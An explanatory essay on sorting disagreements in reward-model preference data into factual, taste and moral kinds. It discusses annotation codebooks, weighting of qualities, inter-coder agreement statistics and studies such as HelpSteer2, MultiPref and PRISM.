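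Annotators may not agree on what they are judging. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotators' verdicts reflect real preferences, gives three readings of "helpful": informative, emotionally supportive and actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. One answer explains how unemployment benefits work, another offers sympathy, and a third lists what to do this week. Three annotators could each choose a different answer even if they agree on which is the most informative, which is the most supportive and which is the most actionable.

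An apparent difference in taste is then a difference in how people understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should fix the question in such cases, whereas personalising the model may be appropriate when people's values really differ. Asking the same annotators again won't reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Developers can instead ask annotators what they took "helpful" to mean, or have them judge the three qualities separately.

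The meaning of "helpful" may also vary between countries. *HelpSteer* (2023), the group's previous dataset, carries a warning that its scores probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful, since all its annotators were based there. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators were also all based in the United States. Helpfulness scores may therefore partly reflect an American community standard.

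### Ways to split a pair

The most direct method is to ask for a separate verdict on each quality, as Wang and colleagues did. A developer can then see, for example, that one answer won on accuracy and the other on tone. Wang and colleagues also argue that scoring verbosity separately helps a reward model avoid treating length as a sign of quality, a mistake that models trained only on overall verdicts sometimes make.

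Narrower questions don't always produce better agreement. Annotators agreed less about coherence, complexity and verbosity than about overall helpfulness, even before the final filtering for agreement on helpfulness. The low figure for coherence is partly a statistical effect, because nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, leaving little variation to agree about. Still, judging which answer is wordier may be harder than a coder expects.

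Under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, annotators gave one combined rating for correctness and completeness, but also ticked separate boxes if an answer contained incorrect information or if key information was missing. The boxes separate the two qualities that the rating merges. To keep an annotator's overall liking for an answer from affecting every score, a developer can also have different people rate different qualities, though this costs more.

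A second method is to rewrite the answers so that they differ in only one quality. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *EVALUESTEER* to separate values from style. They matched 24 statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, with prompts that people had given to chatbots. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two answers that leaned towards opposite sides of the statement, then rewrote each answer in different styles, varying its length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. In some of the resulting pairs the answers take the same side in different styles, and in others they take different sides.

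Ghate and colleagues then gave six reward models a description of an imaginary user's values and preferred style. In some pairs, one answer reflected the user's values but had the wrong style, while the other had the right style but reflected the user's values less. Without instructions about which mattered more, the models chose the answer with the right style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. The descriptions contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the models might have missed the relevant value. But they still favoured style when given four statements of each.

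This result suggests a risk in leaving mixed pairs unsplit. If two responses differ in both moral position and tone, a reward model may learn mainly about the tone, and the moral comparison will then have the effect of a taste comparison. The result is about reward models and artificial users, so it doesn't show that annotators put style first.

Rewriting can also change more than intended. A more confident version of an uncertain medical claim may overstate the evidence, and a longer version may contain new claims. Human checkers judged 98.6% of a sample of Ghate and colleagues' data valid, but a developer who rewrites answers about medicine or law would need to recheck the facts after every rewrite.

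Regression works with the verdicts a developer already has. Someone scores both answers on each quality, and the developer looks for the weights that best predict which answer annotators chose. It is natural to put the differences into the same formula that links scores to verdicts in a reward model:

P(A over B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

Each d is A's score minus B's on one quality, and each w is that quality's weight. If warmth has a weight of 0.5 and A is two points warmer than B but equal on every other quality, the sum is 1 and A should win about 73% of the time.

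Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic. They added four measurements to reward models that otherwise had only the text: an answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best of their ten models then predicted 83% of verdicts, up from 72%. Adding toxicity alone raised the figure to 78%, and length alone raised it to 75%. This fits the idea that one verdict mixes several qualities, but it is weak evidence about annotators' reasons, because the models were small, none of the measurements covered correctness, and a feature can help to predict a choice without having caused it.

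A regression can also give misleading weights. If warm answers in a dataset also tend to be more accurate and nobody has scored accuracy, the weight for warmth also reflects the effect of accuracy. And if half the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, the weight for length comes out near zero, even though they all care about length. Fitting separate weights for different groups of annotators or different types of prompt helps, but only if the developer has guessed which groups differ.

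The last method compares the answers on one quality at a time, in a fixed order, and the first quality on which they differ decides the winner. Franzone and colleagues used such an order for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each of 100 questions with six sets of passages for the models to use, three with the passage needed to answer the question and three without it. If the necessary passage was there, an answer that attempted the question beat one that declined. If both attempted it, the answer better supported by the passages won, with ties decided by correctness and then by completeness. If the passage was missing, declining beat answering and nothing else counted.

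Each of the 600 sets of passages gave six pairs, for a total of 3,600 comparisons. Franzone and colleagues discarded the ties and kept 1,220 pairs, each with a record of the quality that decided it.

| Deciding quality | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether the model answered or declined | 957 |
| Support from the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

The record makes the pairs easy to sort because it lists the quality that decided each one. It also shows something the overall winners alone would not, which is that only 56 of the pairs in a dataset about law, or about 5%, were decided by whether the legal conclusion was correct. A developer who assumed that comparisons on legal questions are about legal accuracy would be wrong about almost all of these pairs.

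The order has some surprising consequences. If the passages contain the answer, a model that answers incorrectly beats one that says it can't tell, because the order puts attempting the question first. An answer with the right conclusion and one unsupported side remark loses to a fully supported answer with the wrong conclusion. Some lawyers would object to both results. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that their order is one of several options and that others would make different trade-offs.

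People didn't make these judgments either. One language model labelled the answers, and the preferences came from applying the order to those labels. When three other models labelled the same answers, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. Franzone and colleagues say this agreement can't replace a check by legal experts.

Even when the deciding quality is known, the two answers in a pair still differ in other ways. Refusals are short, so when declining was the right response, the winner averaged about 12 tokens (pieces of words) and the loser about 104. A reward model could learn from such pairs that short answers are better. Franzone and colleagues therefore rewrote answers to make the lengths more similar. For one model, training on the rewritten pairs raised accuracy on their legal benchmark from 66% to 85%. It makes sense to combine the methods, using an order or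 separate verdicts to find the deciding quality and rewriting to remove other differences that might explain the choice.

### A correct dose and a kind answer

Suppose a healthy adult with a bad headache asks how much paracetamol they can take in a day. One answer is only "4 grams in 24 hours", the usual limit. The other includes sympathy and advice on spacing the doses, but gives the limit as 8 grams, which is enough to damage the liver. An annotator who knows the right dose scores both answers from 0 to 4. The scores are invented.

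| Quality | Kind | Terse answer, right dose | Warm answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Factual | 4 | 0 |
| Completeness | Partly factual, partly taste | 2 | 3 |
| Clarity | Mostly taste | 4 | 4 |
| Warmth | Taste | 1 | 4 |
| Plain average | | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The same individual scores can produce different winners depending on how they are weighted. A plain average gives a tie between a safe answer and a dangerous one. If correctness gets 40% of the weight and the other three qualities get 20% each, the terse answer leads 3.0 to 2.2. If correctness gets 10% and the others get 30% each, the warm answer leads 3.3 to 2.5.

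Even the 40% weight on correctness favors the terse answer only weakly. If the averages served directly as reward scores, its lead of 0.8 would give it a 69% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. Raising the weight to 70% increases the lead to 2.4 and the chance to about 92%.

Suppose another annotator doesn't know the right dose and gives the warm answer 4 for correctness as well. With equal weights, the warm answer's average rises to 3.75 and it wins easily. If the dataset records only the overall verdict, nobody can tell whether this annotator values kindness above safety or has made a mistake about a drug. The separate scores show that it was a mistake. A developer can replace the correctness score with one based on a reliable reference and keep the warmth score, since the annotator is entitled to that opinion.

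If correctness always comes first, the terse answer wins, however kind the other one is. That is clearly right for a question about an overdose. But the same rule would rank a rude answer with no mistakes above an excellent, sympathetic one that gave the wrong year for a drug's approval. A reasonable compromise is to rule out answers with errors that could hurt someone and weigh the qualities of the rest. The developer then has to decide which errors are serious enough to rule an answer out.

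### Who decides the weights

A weight is the answer to a question such as "how much should accuracy count against warmth here?", and a coder can apply the four tests to that question too. Sometimes evidence would settle it. If the developer's only goal is to prevent liver damage, researchers could in principle find out how many people follow each answer and what happens to them. In other cases practice may settle it. How much formality a condolence letter needs, compared with warmth, depends largely on what mourners in a given community expect. The balance between rhythm and imagery in a poem about a goldfish is a matter of taste.

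But someone also has to choose the goal, including whether a company may accept a slightly higher risk of overdoses because most users prefer a friendlier answer. That is a moral question, since people who would put safety first object to the company giving anyone the wrong dose. The dosage comparison can therefore contain a factual difference, a difference of taste and a moral judgment about how much each should count, even though neither answer mentions morality.

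Annotators who give only an overall verdict on helpfulness have to decide for themselves how much weight each quality gets. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people weigh the trade-offs in a word like "helpful" according to their values. Two annotators can agree on every separate quality and still choose different answers. Because they disagree only about the weights, checking the facts again won't resolve the disagreement.

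Developers can also choose weights without seeming to make a judgment at all. Wang and colleagues combined their five attributes by searching for the weights that performed best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. For one of their reward models, the result was:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

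This formula gives "No" a score of 7.6 and the full sentence 6.7 when applied to the ratings in the guidelines' yes-or-no example. Helpfulness accounts for 0.65 of the 0.9 difference. The remaining 0.25 is the longer answer's penalty for verbosity minus its credit for complexity.

Which weights do best on the benchmark is a factual question, since anyone can check the results. Whether those are the right weights depends on the people who chose the benchmark's preferred answers and on the mix of tasks. RewardBench's overall score is the average of its scores for ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning. Counting safety twice could change the best weights, and a search can't determine whether it should count twice.

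If one answer is at least as good as the other on every quality and better on at least one, it wins whatever weights the qualities are given, as long as all the weights are positive. A coder can settle these pairs first and then discuss weights only for pairs in which each answer is better on some quality.

### Pairs with no overall ranking

Some of the remaining pairs may have no correct weights to find. In her introduction to the collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. "Which answer is better?" is therefore incomplete until the developer says what the answers should be better at. Some pairs that look impossible to rank become easy once the developer has done so. For example, the sympathetic answer to the person who has lost their job is better for comforting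 them, while the list of tasks is better for getting them through the week.

Naming the respect in which two things are compared doesn't always help, because that respect may itself combine several values. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang asks the reader to imagine comparing the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of tea, and finding neither better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea, which tastes better than the original, should also taste better than the coffee. For many people it doesn't, so the coffee and the original tea weren't equally good. Chang calls two things related in this way "on a par".

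The same test works for answers from a language model. Suppose an annotator can't say whether the sympathetic answer or the list of tasks is better overall, and the developer then adds a useful phone number to the list. If the two answers were equally good before, the improved list should now be better than the sympathetic answer. If the annotator agrees that the list has improved but still can't rank it above the sympathetic answer, it was wrong to describe the original two as equally good.

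Some philosophers say instead that one option in such cases is better and the person doesn't know which. Chang replies that this is hard to believe when the question is how two drinks taste to the person drinking them. John Broome has argued that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that these comparisons are borderline cases of it. Chang answers that people are happy to settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, whereas a hard choice still seems to call for reasons. Philosophers still disagree, but a coder doesn't need to take a side. On both Chang's view and Broome's, there is no definite winner for the annotator to report.

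Reward models cannot represent such a pair, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. If the sympathetic answer and the original list both score 0 and the phone number raises the list to 0.5, the formula predicts that the improved list will beat each of them 62% of the time. No set of scores can rank the improved list above the original and leave it unranked against the sympathetic answer.

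The test only works on one person at a time. Suppose half the annotators always put sympathy first and the other half always put practical help first. The vote will be 50 to 50 both before and after the developer adds the phone number, even though everybody agrees the number is an improvement and nobody finds the choice hard. The annotators disagree about how much weight to give each quality, but their combined votes look the same as votes on a hard comparison.

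Preference datasets usually have no way to record that an annotator couldn't rank two answers. The annotator has to choose one or, at best, call it a tie, which looks the same as "equally good". When Wang and colleagues turned their scores into preference pairs, they discarded every pair with identical helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs in the training set. Some of the discarded pairs were presumably equal and others may have been hard to compare, but we can't tell which from the scores. A separate option such as "each is better in a different way", along with the verdicts on each quality, would distinguish these pairs from ties. The coder should not classify such a pair as taste just because either choice seems acceptable. In a taste comparison, two people can choose differently and both be right, whereas even a single annotator can find this kind of pair impossible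 to rank.

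## Sorting by hand and how far coders agree

The four tests leave room for judgment, and so does the choice of which differences between two answers to list, so two careful coders can label the same comparison differently. To get labels that other people could reproduce, a developer has to write down the rules, give the same comparisons to more than one coder and measure how often their labels match.

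### Writing a codebook and trying it out

Coders work from a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains how to choose between them. For preference comparisons, it would set out the four tests in order and give worked examples. The most useful examples are those a coder is likely to mislabel, such as two essays on abortion that differ only in an invented statistic.

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) provides a codebook for a closely related task, explaining why crowdworkers disagreed about whether tweets were offensive. The coder picks the main cause of the disagreement from four categories, then a more specific subtype, and does the same for any secondary cause. Each subtype comes with a question about the tweet, such as whether it reports what someone else said. The codebook also settles some borderline cases in advance, which coders would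 otherwise tend to decide by their own rules. For example, bad grammar counts as a cause only if it makes a tweet hard to understand, so coders ignore "your" written for "you're".

Coders need to be able to give more than one label. Sandri and colleagues added this option after feedback from their coder, and about 40% of the tweets ended up with more than one cause. Several labels are the natural way to record a preference comparison that mixes kinds.

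Coders also need a "cannot tell" label, with space for a reason. A coder who knows no pharmacology may be unable to tell whether two answers about a drug interaction contradict each other or give the same advice in different words. If the coder has to choose between "factual" and "taste", the result is a guess that looks the same in the data as a considered label. The reason determines what to do next, since this coder needs help from a pharmacist, while a comparison that the codebook doesn't cover needs a new rule.

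Before the main labelling starts, coders practise on a shared set of comparisons and talk through their differences. They then label a fresh sample separately, so that the developer can measure their agreement. Agreement measured after they discuss these labels is not very informative, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement. For example, in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, two people independently coded 100 of 3,200 requests and responses, chosen to cover different models and types of harm. The researchers calculated agreement from these labels before the two coders discussed their differences and settled on a final set.

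Some disagreements are slips, but if two coders repeatedly disagree about the same kind of comparison, the codebook's rule for it is probably unclear. After rewriting the rule, the developer should measure agreement on new comparisons, since the coders have already resolved their disagreements about the old ones.

Expert coders are expensive, so it helps to know which comparisons they should review. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared labels from three language models, each from a different company, with existing expert labels for 825 utterances. The models' majority label was less accurate when the three disagreed, so experts revising a codebook can start with those cases. They should also see some comparisons picked at random, because all the models may make the same mistake.

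### How to read an agreement score

Suppose two coders label 200 comparisons and give 160 of them the same label, a raw agreement of 80%. Each coder calls 60% of the comparisons factual, 30% taste and 10% moral. If they had handed out these labels at random, both would still have said "factual" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), "taste" 9% of the time and "moral" 1% of the time. They would therefore have agreed on 46% of the comparisons by chance. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how much of the remaining 54% they achieved:

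κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.46) / 0.54 ≈ 0.63

A κ of 1 means the coders agree perfectly, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. A single κ for all the kinds can hide poor agreement on one of them. The invented labels below fit the example exactly.

| | Coder 2: factual | Coder 2: taste | Coder 2: moral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
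| Coder 1: factual | 110 | 8 | 2 | 120 |
| Coder 1: taste | 8 | 42 | 10 | 60 |
| Coder 1: moral | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |

Each coder labeled 20 comparisons moral, but they agreed on only 8. Agreement (κ) is 0.79 on whether a comparison is factual, but 0.33 on whether it is moral. A developer who planned to treat moral comparisons differently would depend on the least reliable label, so it makes sense to calculate agreement for each kind separately.

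The mix of kinds also affects κ. If each coder calls 90% of the comparisons factual, 8% taste and 2% moral, chance agreement rises to about 82%, and the same 80% raw agreement gives a κ slightly below zero. This is fair, because with those proportions the coders can't have agreed on any taste or moral comparison.

The coders in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* had much better scores. They agreed every time on whether the model had complied. They disagreed on whether a refusal was explicit in 2 of 77 responses, which gives 97.4% raw agreement and a κ of 0.82. κ is undefined for hedging because neither coder found any, so chance agreement was 100% and the formula divides by zero.

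A coder can see in the text whether a refusal is explicit, but it is harder to tell why people disagreed. When a second linguist coded 200 of Sandri and colleagues' tweets, agreement (κ) was 0.59. Of the 14 studies with human coders covered in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), half did worse, with reliability scores of 0.4 or lower.

### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hand-coded preference comparisons. They used the individual verdicts from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that HelpSteer2's makers had filtered out because annotators disagreed.

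Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. MultiPref's annotators had marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored the two answers separately, so they treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged by this definition.

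This definition is fairly loose, since it is met even when one annotator firmly prefers A and another only slightly prefers B. Among the pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside to test reward models, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 74 of 500 from MultiPref (about 15%) and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2 (about 12%).

They read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence, grouped into four classes. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. The last column, which isn't part of their scheme, gives the kind that the four tests would usually assign.

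| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | None until someone fixes the reading |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste, or a missing fact about the user |
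| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Mixed, often partly moral |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Factual |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Depends on the reason for refusing |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% | Often taste or community standard |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% | Factual |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The refusal rows also seem to overlap, since two give the reason for refusing (safety or capabilities) and the other two show which answers were refusals.

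Style accounts for about half of all the causes recorded in MultiPref and two-thirds of those in HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model answers in 356 words and the other in 53. A coder can see this difference in length but can't tell whether it influenced anyone's choice. Verbosity may be the most common cause partly because it is the easiest to notice.

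Some annotators miss errors in the answers or consider them less serious than others do. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain group of integers. One answer names a method for factoring numbers and the other a method for listing primes. Neither method finds a generator on its own, so an annotator needs to know number theory to work out which answer is less wrong. A mathematician could correct a mistaken verdict.

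Disagreements about capabilities are usually factual too. A user types "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" and one answer says the expression can't be evaluated, while the other tries to interpret it. Three times nine minus seven is 20, so the first answer is wrong. Disagreements about safety can involve facts, company rules and moral judgment at once.

About a fifth of the pairs had prompts with more than one valid reading. For example, one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," referring to a database program. The first answer speaks as the server and calls itself robust and scalable. The second shows a command prompt, as the real program would.

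Coders can mark such pairs with a separate flag for underspecification. To decide whether to use the flag, the coder can write down the request that each answer fulfils. If the requests differ and a reasonable user could have meant either, the coder flags the pair and applies the tests once for each reading. The first answer fails if the user wanted a working imitation of the program, which makes the comparison factual, while the second fails if the user wanted a playful monologue.

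Coders could easily overuse the underspecification flag, because hardly any prompt specifies how long or how technical the answer should be. Zhang and colleagues reserve the flag for cases in which the task is unclear, and they put length and complexity under style. Complexity is a borderline case. For one user who asked about Schrödinger's cat, the right level of detail depends on how much physics they know. They had overheard the term and weren't sure what it meant, which is some evidence that a simple explanation would suit them.

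The scheme has no class for moral and political judgment or for community standards. Two essays on opposite sides of assisted dying would divide annotators, but a coder would have to put the pair under style or leave it without a cause. Moral judgment appears mainly in refusals, as when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one answer rejects the practice while the other lists some methods. A developer therefore can't find the moral comparisons by adding up rows in this table.

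The percentages also don't show how common each kind is in a whole dataset, because Zhang and colleagues looked only at pairs on which annotators disagreed. Errors contributed to 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, which is about 5% of all its pairs, and the corresponding figure for HelpSteer2 is about 6%. The share of factual comparisons is presumably much larger, because when all the annotators spot the same mistake, they agree and the pair is left out of the sample. The frequencies depend on the prompts too. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which may explain why safety is a common cause of disagreement there and absent from the HelpSteer2 figures.

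To check the scheme, three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's κ was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, with two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Zhang and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's α, which also corrects for chance, using a measure that gives partial credit. It was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. For example, if one coder chooses verbosity and another chooses both verbosity and format, they share one of two causes, which gives 1/2. The measure multiplies this by 2/3 because one set contains the other, so the labels count as a third of a match.

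Coders sorting comparisons into fact, taste and moral judgment might agree more often, because someone who confuses verbosity with format would still call the difference a matter of taste. But these coders had created the scheme themselves, and people who knew it only from a codebook would probably agree less often.

### Answers, annotators and tasks

Sandri and colleagues found a very different mix of causes of disagreement in their 2,574 tweets. Five crowdworkers had judged each tweet, and at least one had disagreed with the others. Subjectivity was the main cause for 66% of the tweets, ambiguity for 20% and missing information for 14%. Carelessness was the main cause for only 12 tweets, which Sandri and colleagues attribute to strict quality control when the dataset was made.

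Those 12 tweets aren't comparable with the 14% and 24% for errors in the preference datasets, because they were cases of careless annotation, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted faults in the answers. A careful annotator may still not know that an answer uses the wrong algorithm.

Subjectivity, the largest category, mixes several kinds. It includes a tweet that calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation and another that uses a swear word to complain about a second wave of covid-19. How offensive the swear word is depends on a community's standards, which a poll could measure, but a poll wouldn't settle the political argument behind the first tweet. Neither scheme separates taste from moral judgment, because both were designed to explain why people disagree, not what would settle the matter. A codebook for preference comparisons should record the kind and the cause separately. For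 example, if annotators disagree about which of two paracetamol doses is right, the kind is factual and the cause is an error that some of them missed.

Both schemes also look for the causes of disagreement mainly in the text. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how far disagreement depends on the task. They gave 33 graduate students in computer science 720 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, each with two possible answers. Two students judged each item, rating every answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, comparing the same answers in pairs.

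Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted κ of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. But the students disagreed about mostly different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between these two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. If the disputes had fallen on items at random, the overlap would have been roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task.

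Individual students weren't very consistent either. The preference a student gave in a direct comparison matched the one implied by the same student's ratings only 60% of the time. No student did the same task twice, so it's unclear whether the disputed items changed because the format changed or because people's judgments vary from day to day. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, so a student may have understood it differently on the two occasions.

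Other evidence suggests that when coders follow a codebook, the text affects how often they disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models disagreed with human coders, and with one another, much more often on texts that had also divided the humans. This pattern would be unlikely if disagreement had little to do with the text or the codebook.

Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The format may explain part of the gap, since MultiPref's annotators compared answers directly and HelpSteer2's scored them one at a time. A coder therefore can't assume that a split vote is a permanent property of a pair.

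### Sorting while collecting comparisons

A developer can ask people to do some of the sorting as they write their prompts, instead of hiring coders afterwards. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose one of three conversation types before writing each opening prompt, and were asked to complete two conversations of each type.

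In unguided conversations, participants could ask about anything. In values-guided ones, they were asked to discuss something that was important to them or represented their values, for example about work, religion or family. In controversy-guided ones, they were asked to discuss "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".

The instructions changed what people talked about. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more in controversy-guided conversations, while relationships, job searches and religion came up more in values-guided ones. Unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture. The type of conversation also affected which models people liked. Zephyr-7b ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and the reverse was true of claude-2.

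These types label only the prompts, so they don't show how the answers differ. A participant could choose the controversial type and then ask for the legal time limit on abortion in France, which anyone can look up. Kirk and colleagues warn that the conversation type doesn't map perfectly onto how subjective a conversation is. The types are more useful for making sure a dataset contains enough moral comparisons than for identifying them.

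After each conversation, participants also rated how important various reasons had been to their choice, using statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". These ratings come closer to showing which difference between the answers decided a comparison. However, except for safety, they were strongly correlated with how well participants thought the answer had performed on the same quality. Someone who thought an answer was well written tended to report choosing it for that reason, even though the other answers may have been just as well written.

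MultiPref offers another way to sort at this stage because, according to *ResponseRank*, its annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as an overall one. If an annotator considers two answers equally truthful but prefers one overall, accuracy probably didn't decide the overall preference. If the annotator prefers the same answer on truthfulness and overall, the pair is worth checking against a reliable source. The annotator's preferences can't replace that check, since they only show what the annotator believed.

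### Who can tell a fact from an opinion

A developer might also ask annotators directly whether each comparison is factual, but many people would find this difficult. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 YouGov survey in which 2,500 Americans sorted twelve political statements into fact and opinion. Six could be proved or disproved with evidence, such as the statement that health care costs per person in the United States are the highest in the developed world. The other six depended on values, such as the statement that abortion should be legal in most cases.

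On average, respondents classified 59.9% of the statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Nearly half of them (45.7%) did no better than chance. They did worst on the statement that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which only 26% classified as a statement of fact. It counts as one because evidence can show that it is false. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people reasoned that those who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. A coder who made the same mistake would classify a comparison as taste or moral judgment because one of the answers was wrong.

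Mettler and Mondak then separated partisan errors from the rest. Six of the twelve statements suited each party, three of them facts and three opinions. Respondents showed partisan bias by classifying statements that suited their own party as facts and those that suited the other party as opinions. Accuracy averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, where nine correct answers out of twelve score (9 − 3)/12, or 0.5. Partisan error averaged 0.29 on a similar scale, and other errors made up the remaining 0.45. Someone guessing at random would score about 0.11 on both accuracy and partisan error, so the true figures are somewhat lower, but luck can't explain most of either.

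People with more education, more political knowledge and greater cognitive ability classified more statements correctly, mainly because they made fewer non-partisan errors. Their partisan error was about as high as everyone else's. Partisan error rose with the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party's politicians and the other party's. This effect was stronger among Republicans, who were also the only group whose accuracy fell as the gap widened.

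The survey doesn't show how well trained coders would do, because respondents had no codebook and faced only political statements. Some of the statements were also debatable. One was that the Islamic State group had lost "a significant portion" of its territory. Mettler and Mondak say they would now call it borderline, since people can differ over what is significant. A codebook can deal with such a claim by splitting it into how much territory the group lost, which is factual, and whether that amount is significant.

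The results suggest how to choose coders. A short test with false factual statements and popular opinions would identify people who confuse "factual" with "true", but a general knowledge test or a degree requirement would do little to reduce partisan error. For political comparisons, a developer should recruit coders with different political views and have at least one from each side label every pair. The developer can then check whether each coder tends to call their own side's claims factual and the other side's claims opinion. Two coders with the same politics may make the same partisan errors, which would raise their κ.

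## What the pattern of votes can and cannot reveal

Hand coding is slow, and coders can bring their own politics to it. Using the annotators' votes, which developers already have, would be easier, but the split of votes on one comparison doesn't show which kind it is. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Like the earlier vote of 7 to 3, this could mean that A is the correct answer to a hard factual question, which each annotator has a 60% chance of getting right, or that the answers are two poems and 60% of people like A better. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because 6,000 out of 10,000 fits both explanations equally well.

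### Asking the same people again

A developer can learn more by showing the same annotators the same pair a second time. If A is the right answer to a hard question and each annotator chooses it 60% of the time, at random, the chance that an annotator gives the same verdict twice is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so only about half would do so. If the 60–40 split comes from settled tastes in poetry, nearly all of them would. It doesn't take many people to tell these two extremes apart, since the chance that ten annotators would all repeat random verdicts is 0.52¹⁰, or about 1 in 700.

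Repeat rates can also fall between the extremes. If people differ in how likely they are to choose A, the expected rate is:

repeat rate = m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

Here m is the average chance of choosing A, and V is the variance of that chance from person to person. With m at 0.6, V is 0 if everyone has the same 60% chance and 0.24 if each person always repeats their own verdict. A repeat rate of 76% puts V at 0.12, halfway between the two. More than one mix of annotators could produce that value. Half might have firm views, split 60 to 40, while the other half answer at random with a 60% chance of choosing A. Or nobody might be completely firm, with half choosing A about 95% of the time and the rest about 25% of the time.

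The formula doesn't depend on whether A is correct. Suppose two answers disagree about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but people who think it is will probably still think so next week. If 40 of the 100 annotators believe it, the vote is 60 to 40 and nearly everyone votes the same way when asked again, as with the poems. Unstable votes don't identify the kind of comparison either, since someone who hardly cares which poem wins may pick the other one next time.

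| Kind | If verdicts change | If verdicts repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Annotators are guessing or making slips | Annotators know the answer or hold a settled false belief |
| Taste | Annotators hardly care which answer wins | Annotators have settled tastes |
| Moral | Annotators are torn or haven't thought about it | Annotators have settled convictions |

Re-asking therefore separates noise from settled disagreement, but it doesn't separate fact from taste. It can also make noise look settled if annotators remember their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, preferably in different sessions. Swapping the order of the answers the second time also makes sense, because otherwise someone who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent.

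Language models can also disagree consistently. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models labelled lyrics twice for themes such as self-esteem and the search for recognition. The models matched their own earlier labels better than they matched one another. For recognition, agreement between models (κ) was 0.421 in one round and 0.419 in the other. The models evidently differ consistently in how they apply the label, but we can't tell from this whether there is a correct way to apply it.

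### What agreement, expertise and evidence add

A unanimous vote doesn't show that a comparison is factual, just as a split vote doesn't show that it is a matter of taste. Nearly everyone would rather read a recipe in numbered steps than in one block of capital letters, but that preference is still a taste. People can also agree on a moral judgment, as nearly everyone does in condemning someone who robs a bank to pay for a holiday.

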